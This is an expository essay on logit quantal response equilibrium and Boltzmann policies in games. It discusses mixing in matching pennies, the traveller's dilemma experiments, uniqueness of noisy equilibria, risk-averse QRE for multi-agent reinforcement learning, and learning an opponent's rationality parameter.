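Any single-agent derivation of the Boltzmann policy can be applied to a game by treating the other players as part of the environment. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that this is exact only while the others keep their policies fixed, and that it fails when all the players learn at once. A justification specific to games would have to come from how players affect one another. There are three candidates: games can require players to randomise, they can magnify small errors, and noise can leave a game with a single equilibrium that is easy to compute. However, an equilibrium of noisy players requires each player to know how noisy the others are.

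### Randomness that a player needs

A lone agent who can see the whole state never needs to randomise. Pitis notes that, for such an agent, the value of a random policy is an average of the values of deterministic policies, so it can't exceed the value of the best one. If the agent does behave randomly, we have to explain the randomness as error, saved effort or variation that the observer can't see.

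The exception is an agent who can't see the state. Suppose a robot with no memory starts at either end of a row of three rooms, wants to reach the middle one and can't tell the two ends apart. If it always goes left, it stays stuck whenever it starts at the left end. If it tosses a coin at each step, it gets there in two steps on average. (With a memory, it could simply try left and then right.)

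Matching pennies seems to justify a random policy better than human error does, but the randomness it requires differs from that of a Boltzmann policy. A player needs to randomise even if she remembers everything, because an opponent who can predict her will beat her every time. But a Boltzmann policy always gives equally good actions equal probability, whereas in the Nash equilibrium of Ochs's game, Column plays Left only 20 percent of the time, although Left and Right are worth the same to her. A Boltzmann player would do that only if Left were worse than Right by (log 4)/λ, or about 1.39/λ.

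Logit quantal response equilibrium (QRE) still approaches the Nash equilibrium as λ grows, because Row keeps playing Up slightly more than half the time. For large λ the excess is about 0.69/λ, which makes Left worse for Column by exactly the amount needed to keep Column's choices close to their Nash probabilities. Pham and colleagues describe the limit as an even split among the best actions, which is right for a lone agent but not for Column.

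Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, report how people mix in games they play only once. In their version of matching pennies, Row gets 80 cents for Top-Left or Bottom-Right and 40 cents otherwise, and Column gets 80 cents whenever Row's symmetric payoff would be 40, and 40 cents otherwise. They then changed only Row's payoff for Top-Left. Fifty students took part, half in each role:

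| Row's payoff for Top-Left | Top, Nash | Top, observed | Left, Nash | Left, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
| 320 | 50% | 96% | 12.5% | 16% |
| 44 | 50% | 8% | 91% | 80% |

Row players mixed evenly only when the payoffs were symmetric. Goeree and Holt suggest that the Nash equilibrium sometimes works only by coincidence, when payoffs are symmetric and errors in either direction lose the same amount. When the prize was 320, Row players chose Top 96 percent of the time, which a player randomising to be unpredictable would not do. The logit formula predicts the direction of the change correctly, but no logit QRE with a common λ has Row playing Top more than about 85 percent of the time at that prize.

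### Private payoffs instead of mistakes

Harsanyi's account of mixing, which game theorists call purification, needs neither errors nor deliberate randomness. Suppose that every Row player in Ochs's game receives a private bonus for playing Up, equally likely to be anything between −δ and δ, and that every Column player receives a bonus for Left drawn in the same way. Players know their own bonus but not their opponent's. Row plays Up if 5q − 1 plus the bonus is positive, and Column plays Left if 1 − 2p plus the bonus is positive. For δ up to 1, the frequencies must therefore satisfy

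$$p = \frac12 + \frac{5q - 1}{2\delta}, \qquad q = \frac12 + \frac{1 - 2p}{2\delta}$$

With δ = 1, the solution has 71 percent of Rows playing Up and 29 percent of Columns playing Left. With δ = 0.1, the figures are 53 and 20 percent, and they approach the Nash equilibrium as the bonuses shrink to zero. The mixture comes from differences between players that their opponents can't see, not from players randomizing or making mistakes.

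To produce logit QRE, the private payoff bonuses must not shrink and must have a Gumbel distribution, just as a lone agent's errors must. Purification explains why a population might look random, but it gives no new reason to expect the exponential form. Goeree and colleagues note that some QREs, such as those based on Luce's ratio rule, can't be explained by such bonuses.

Tiny private differences also can't explain the results with a prize of 320, because they would leave Row close to 50 percent. Either the differences are substantial or something else explains the results. Observing the same person repeatedly could help distinguish private differences from mistakes. Someone with a lasting private bonus should keep choosing the same action, while someone who makes new mistakes each time should vary.

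### Errors that other players respond to

The case for noise in games is much stronger when players' errors reinforce one another, and the traveller's dilemma is the standard example. In Goeree and Holt's version, each player claims a whole number of cents from 180 to 300. Both receive the lower claim, and the higher claimant pays the other a penalty R. A player always earns more by undercutting the other by one cent, so both claim 180 in the Nash equilibrium.

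The same 50 students played once with a penalty of R = 180 and once with R = 5. They played other games in between, and the order alternated. With R = 180, close to 80 percent claimed 180, and the average claim was 201. With R = 5, about as many claimed the maximum or close to it, and the average was 280. Changing the penalty moved most claims from one end of the range to the other, although the Nash prediction was the same in both games.

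To see how much of this can be explained by noise, suppose that λ = 0.1, with payoffs in cents, and that the opponent is certain to claim 180. Any higher claim then loses R. With R = 180, the player is e¹⁸ times as likely to claim 180 as any particular higher amount, and so almost always claims 180. With R = 5, the player is only 1.65 times as likely to claim 180 as any particular higher amount, and there are 120 higher amounts. The player therefore claims 180 about 1 percent of the time, and the average claim is about 240, the middle of the range.

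That is a solitary decision with noise. If the opponent's claims are spread out too, high claims stop being mistakes. Against someone who is equally likely to make any claim, the best claim with R = 5 is about 290. Both players therefore raise their claims, which makes high claims better still, and the average claim in the logit QRE is about 281. One player's noise alone could raise the average only to the middle of the range, so the rest of the increase comes from the players' responses to each other. With R = 180 and the same λ, both players stay at 180.

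The close match with the observed average of 280 is partly luck, because the predicted and observed distributions are very different. At λ = 0.1, the QRE puts about a third of claims at 290 or above, and that share stays below one half at every value of λ. In the experiment the share was around 80 percent, so the remaining fifth must have averaged well under 250. This looks more like a mixture of two kinds of player than one noisy kind. The QRE also fails to predict the fifth of players who claimed more than 180 when the penalty was large.

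Experience doesn't remove the effect. Goeree and Holt summarise an earlier experiment by Capra and co-authors, in which groups played repeatedly with changing partners and could claim between 80 and 200. The average claims in the last three rounds were:

| Penalty | 5 | 10 | 20 | 25 | 50 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average claim | 195 | 186 | 119 | 138 | 85 | 81 |

The Nash prediction is 80 throughout. With a penalty of 5, the average claim rose from about 180 in the first round to 196 in the fifth, so players were moving away from the Nash equilibrium as they learned. Logit QRE came close to the distributions of claims in the last five rounds. It did better here than in the one-shot games, as expected, because the theory assumes players know how the others behave.

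In *Experiments with the Traveler's Dilemma*, Becchetti, Basu and Stanca tested the feedback more directly by changing each player's penalty separately. If only my opponent's penalty rises, my own payoffs for any pair of claims needn't change, so I have a reason to claim less only if I expect her to claim less. Raising the opponent's penalty significantly lowered claims when a player's own penalty was low. But changing only a player's own penalty was enough to account for the whole effect of changing both. When penalties were unequal, players' expectations also didn't match their opponents' claims. Feedback therefore seems to exist, but it is weaker than a QRE implies, and the beliefs behind it are partly wrong.

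Noise isn't the only explanation for high claims either. *A Model of Human Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* proposes a "cooperative equilibrium", in which claims also fall as the penalty rises. For Goeree and Holt's game, it predicts claims of 296 or 297 with the small penalty and 180 with the large one. The paper also cites a version with a maximum of 100 in which 38 of 45 game theorists claimed 90 or more. They presumably knew the Nash equilibrium, so their claims are hard to attribute to poor reasoning, though they may well have expected others to claim a lot.

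The matching pennies results are harder to explain by cooperation. With a prize of 320, Top-Left pays the two players 360 cents in total, compared with 120 for any other outcome. Players who cared about the total would have aimed for Top-Left, but only 16 percent of Columns chose Left. The two games are good evidence that people respond to the size of possible losses and expect others to do the same, but they aren't evidence for the exponential over other rules with this property. Equilibrium isn't strictly needed to explain the results either, since one noisy response to a random opponent produces most of the rise in claims.

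### When noise leaves only one equilibrium

Noise is also mathematically useful because it limits how sharply players react to one another. With two actions, each extra unit of payoff for one action raises its probability by at most λ/4. The two drivers each get 1 for keeping to the same side of the road, so if one driver's probability of going left changes by d, the payoff difference facing the other changes by 2d, and the other's probability changes by at most λd/2. When the first driver responds to that change, the first driver's probability changes by at most λ²d/4.

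If λ is below 2, this change is smaller than the one we began with. Each round of responses therefore brings any two starting points closer together, which makes the process a contraction. Responses leave an equilibrium unchanged, so two different equilibria could not move closer together. There can therefore be only one, and repeated responses will converge to it. In this game, the bound on λ can't be raised, since the path of solutions splits into three at λ = 2.

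The same reasoning works for n players whose rewards differ by at most D. A sufficient condition for a unique logit QRE is

$$\lambda D (n - 1) < 2$$

With two players, this condition keeps the odds of choosing the best action over the worst below about 7.4 to one. With ten players, it keeps them below 1.25 to one, so the players choose almost at random. The condition is often stricter than necessary. In the stag hunt, it guarantees a unique solution only for λ below 1/2, but the solution is unique until λ reaches roughly 3.6.

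The zero-sum polymatrix games that Leonardos and colleagues studied need no such limit. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) gives a short proof that they have only one QRE, which doesn't depend on how the players learn. Suppose that p and q are both logit QREs. If we take logarithms of the Boltzmann formula for each and subtract, we get

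$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_i \big[D(p_i \,\|\, q_i) + D(q_i \,\|\, p_i)\big] = \sum_i \sum_a \big(p_i(a) - q_i(a)\big)\big(r_i(a; p) - r_i(a; q)\big)$$

where rᵢ(a; p) is player i's expected reward from action a when the others follow p. The right-hand side is made up of sums of all the players' payoffs, so it is zero. The left-hand side is positive unless p and q are the same.

Outside such games, multiple equilibria can return once players are precise enough. In *Stability of Mixed-Strategy-Based Iterative Logit Quantal Response Dynamics in Game Theory*, Zhuang, Di and Wu (2014) suggest keeping only the QREs that players would reach by responding repeatedly to one another. They report that for certain games these stable equilibria predict behaviour better than QRE in general or Nash equilibrium. In the stag hunt at λ = 4, their rule removes the solution in which each hunter goes after the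 stag 87 percent of the time, but keeps the other two. In Ochs's game at λ = 3, it removes even the only QRE, because repeated responses jump back and forth around it.

### Adding risk aversion

Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2025), in *Tractable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Behavioral Economics*, know of no class of quantal response equilibria that is efficiently computable in every game. The amount of noise needed to make an equilibrium efficiently computable depends on the size of the rewards and the number of actions, which may not be known in advance. They avoid this problem by making players risk-averse as well as noisy.

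In a risk-averse QRE, each player evaluates a policy πᵢ as if an adversary could change the other players' behaviour to her disadvantage, but had to pay for moving it away from what they really do:

$$\max_{\pi_i} \min_{p} \; r_i(\pi_i, p) + \frac{1}{\tau_i} D(p, \pi_{-i}) + \frac{1}{\lambda_i} H(\pi_i)$$

Here π₋ᵢ is the others' actual behaviour, p is the adversary's version of it, D is a penalty on the distance between the two, and H is entropy. τ measures risk aversion. As τ falls to zero, the adversary becomes powerless and the model reduces to logit QRE. As τ grows, the player prepares for the worst case.

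In Ochs's game, when Column plays Left 20 percent of the time, Up pays Row 4 with probability 0.2 and Down pays 1 with probability 0.8, so both are worth 0.8 on average. If D is the KL divergence, τ = 1 and Row judges each action separately, Up's value falls to 0.22 and Down's to 0.70.

The adversaries make the problem easier because each has interests directly opposed to those of one player. Adding them turns a game with n players into one with 2n, in which every payoff appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The original players' conflicting payoffs cancel, much as they do in a zero-sum game, and what remains is the effect of the penalties and the noise. For two players and suitable penalties, Mazumdar and colleagues prove that an equilibrium is easy to compute whenever

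$$\lambda_1 \lambda_2 \le \tau_1 \tau_2$$

This condition doesn't involve the payoffs. If it holds, players can find the equilibrium using any no-regret learning rule, meaning one that does at least as well in the long run as the best fixed choice would have. Mazumdar and colleagues extend the result to more players and to Markov games with a fixed number of steps, working backwards from the last step.

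The condition is an odd description of people. If both players are alike, it requires τ to be at least as large as λ, so more careful players must also be more pessimistic, and there is no obvious psychological reason for the two traits to go together. For example, if her opponent's choices give a player an even chance of 0 or 4, she values that chance at about 0.68 when λ = τ = 1, but at only 0.23 when λ = τ = 3.

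Mazumdar and colleagues compared their model with data from 13 matching pennies games in earlier experiments, and found parameters inside the computable region that reproduced average play to within 1 percent. But the model has four parameters, two values of λ and two of τ, to fit two frequencies in each game, so a close fit was likely. Estimating the parameters from some of the games and using them to predict play in the others would be more informative.

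Zhang and Mazumdar (2025), in *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics*, show when the equilibrium is also unique and changes only gradually with the payoffs. They extend the approach to two-player Markov games with no fixed end, where a version of Q-learning converges if the discount factor satisfies

$$\gamma \le \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + 2L\big(\sqrt{m_1} + \sqrt{m_2}\big)}$$

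Here m₁ and m₂ are the players' numbers of actions, L is how fast the risk penalty can change, and α measures how strongly noise and risk aversion restrain the players' responses. With two actions each and α = L = 1, the discount factor γ can be at most 0.15, so a reward two steps away counts for at most about 2 percent of its value. The theorem also requires the penalty to satisfy the triangle inequality, which the KL divergence doesn't. It is unclear which penalties qualify, because the conditions for α assume a smooth penalty, and a smooth penalty that satisfies the triangle inequality must be zero everywhere. If a long distance is split into many tiny steps, the smooth penalties for those steps add up to almost zero, and by the triangle inequality the penalty for the whole distance can't exceed their sum.

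*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to games with very many states, where a program has to estimate Q-values from features. These estimates always contain errors, and a tiny error can change a Nash equilibrium to a very different set of strategies, while the risk-averse QRE changes only a little. In the paper's coordination tasks, agents trained this way did about as well as Nash-based ones with the partners they had trained with, and were substantially more robust with unfamiliar partners. A higher λ improves the learning guarantee but makes the condition for easy computation harder to meet.

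These are good reasons to build artificial agents with some noise in their policies, but they are little evidence that people choose by the formula. People probably don't play an equilibrium that nobody could compute in a reasonable time, so being computable counts in a model's favour, but only slightly, because many wrong models are easy to compute too. And a learning rule that converges after thousands of rounds can't explain what students do in a game they play once.

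### Knowing how noisy everybody else is

None of the single-agent derivations specifies what a player believes about the others. Random errors, maximum entropy and costly thinking all turn expected rewards into probabilities, but in a game those rewards depend on what the player thinks the others will do. QRE adds the assumption that she is right. Maximising entropy over everyone's actions at once avoids this assumption but makes rivals behave like a team. Letting players respond to each other's current actions also avoids it, but makes two drivers match far more often than a QRE allows.

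A wrong belief about another player's noise is enough to keep the players out of equilibrium. Suppose both players in Ochs's game have λ = 1, but Row thinks Column has λ = 5 and solves the equations on that basis. Row then expects Left 28 percent of the time instead of 39, and plays Up 60 percent of the time instead of 72. Row would still be following a Boltzmann policy, but the pair wouldn't be in a QRE. Friedman and Ward's students made broadly similar mistakes when asked what they expected.

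QRE's assumption that players have correct beliefs also fits poorly with the usual explanation for noise. Compte describes a reading in which QRE is a short-cut for modelling inexperienced players, who misjudge which strategy is best because they are still learning. But such players would probably not know their opponents' exact choice probabilities. Players with enough experience to know them should also have learned what their own actions are worth. λ should then rise and play should approach a Nash equilibrium, unless learning itself becomes unstable, as Compte argues.

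The tension disappears if the noise comes from private payoffs. Experience can teach a player how often others choose each action without removing the differences in taste that cause the variation. Logit QRE therefore makes most sense as a model of experienced players with lasting or recurring private reasons for their choices. But λ then measures how much tastes vary, and the players aren't boundedly rational.

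### Noisy opponents without equilibrium

An analyst can use the Boltzmann formula to model other people's choices without assuming equilibrium. Guo and Gmytrasiewicz (2011), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality of Agents During Interactions*, describe an agent who treats her opponent as a Boltzmann chooser with an unknown λ, learns about λ by watching the opponent, and takes the best action against the choices she predicts. She doesn't assume that the opponent knows anything about her own noise.

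In the simplest case, the opponent faces the same choice again and again, and the observer knows the expected rewards. After n choices with total reward u, her beliefs about λ have the form

$$f(\lambda) \propto \frac{\exp(\lambda u)}{\big(\sum_b \exp(\lambda\, r(b))\big)^n}$$

Each new choice adds its reward to u and 1 to n, so she has to remember only two numbers. To start, Guo and Gmytrasiewicz set n to zero and u to a small negative number, which makes the initial beliefs nearly flat. For an opponent with actions worth 0, 2 and 10, and u starting at −0.1, the results are:

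| Observed choices | Average λ | Predicted probability of the best action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 0.988 |
| Best action 3 times | 10.2 | 0.996 |
| Best action 30 times | 10.5 | 0.9996 |
| Each action once | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| Each action 10 times | 0.03 | 0.40 |

Thirty good choices barely change the estimate, because an opponent with λ = 2 would almost never make a mistake here either. One choice of each action reduces the average λ by a factor of more than 90. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the starting beliefs, under which the opponent is treated as very rational until she makes a mistake. This could lead to large losses against a careless player who happens to begin well.

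The method becomes harder to use when the opponent's expected rewards change. If the rewards take one of a few known forms, the observer can keep a separate count for each form. Guo and Gmytrasiewicz show that if the rewards can take any value, the formula lacks the property that made the two-number summary possible. The observer then has to approximate, either by grouping similar cases or by calculating numerically.

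A more serious limitation is that the observer must know the opponent's expected rewards, which in a game depend on what the opponent expects the observer to do. In Ochs's game, a Column player with λ = 1 plays Left half the time if she expects Row to play Up half the time, but only 29 percent of the time if she expects Row to play Up 95 percent of the time. Guo and Gmytrasiewicz treat these beliefs as part of the opponent's type. They assume that the observer can see or compute the type, instead of assuming that the beliefs are correct.

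Modelling an opponent's own beliefs is often better than assuming equilibrium when the analyst faces one opponent for a short period in an unfamiliar game, and can ask what she expects or infer it from what she has seen. A driver making a single merge is in roughly this position. QRE is more suitable for a large population that has played the same game many times, where the analyst sees only overall frequencies, not individual beliefs.

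QRE also has an advantage in predicting behaviour under different rules. Suppose people in the traveller's dilemma are in the QRE for a penalty of 5 and λ = 0.1, and the penalty then rises to 180. An analyst who kept using a model fitted to opponents' past claims would conclude that the best claim was now about 250. In the new QRE, everybody claims 180, because QRE allows for opponents' response to the larger penalty. In the experiment, the average claim was 201. Refitting the model after a few rounds under the new rules could correct its prediction, but someone who has to choose the penalty beforehand doesn't have data from those rounds.
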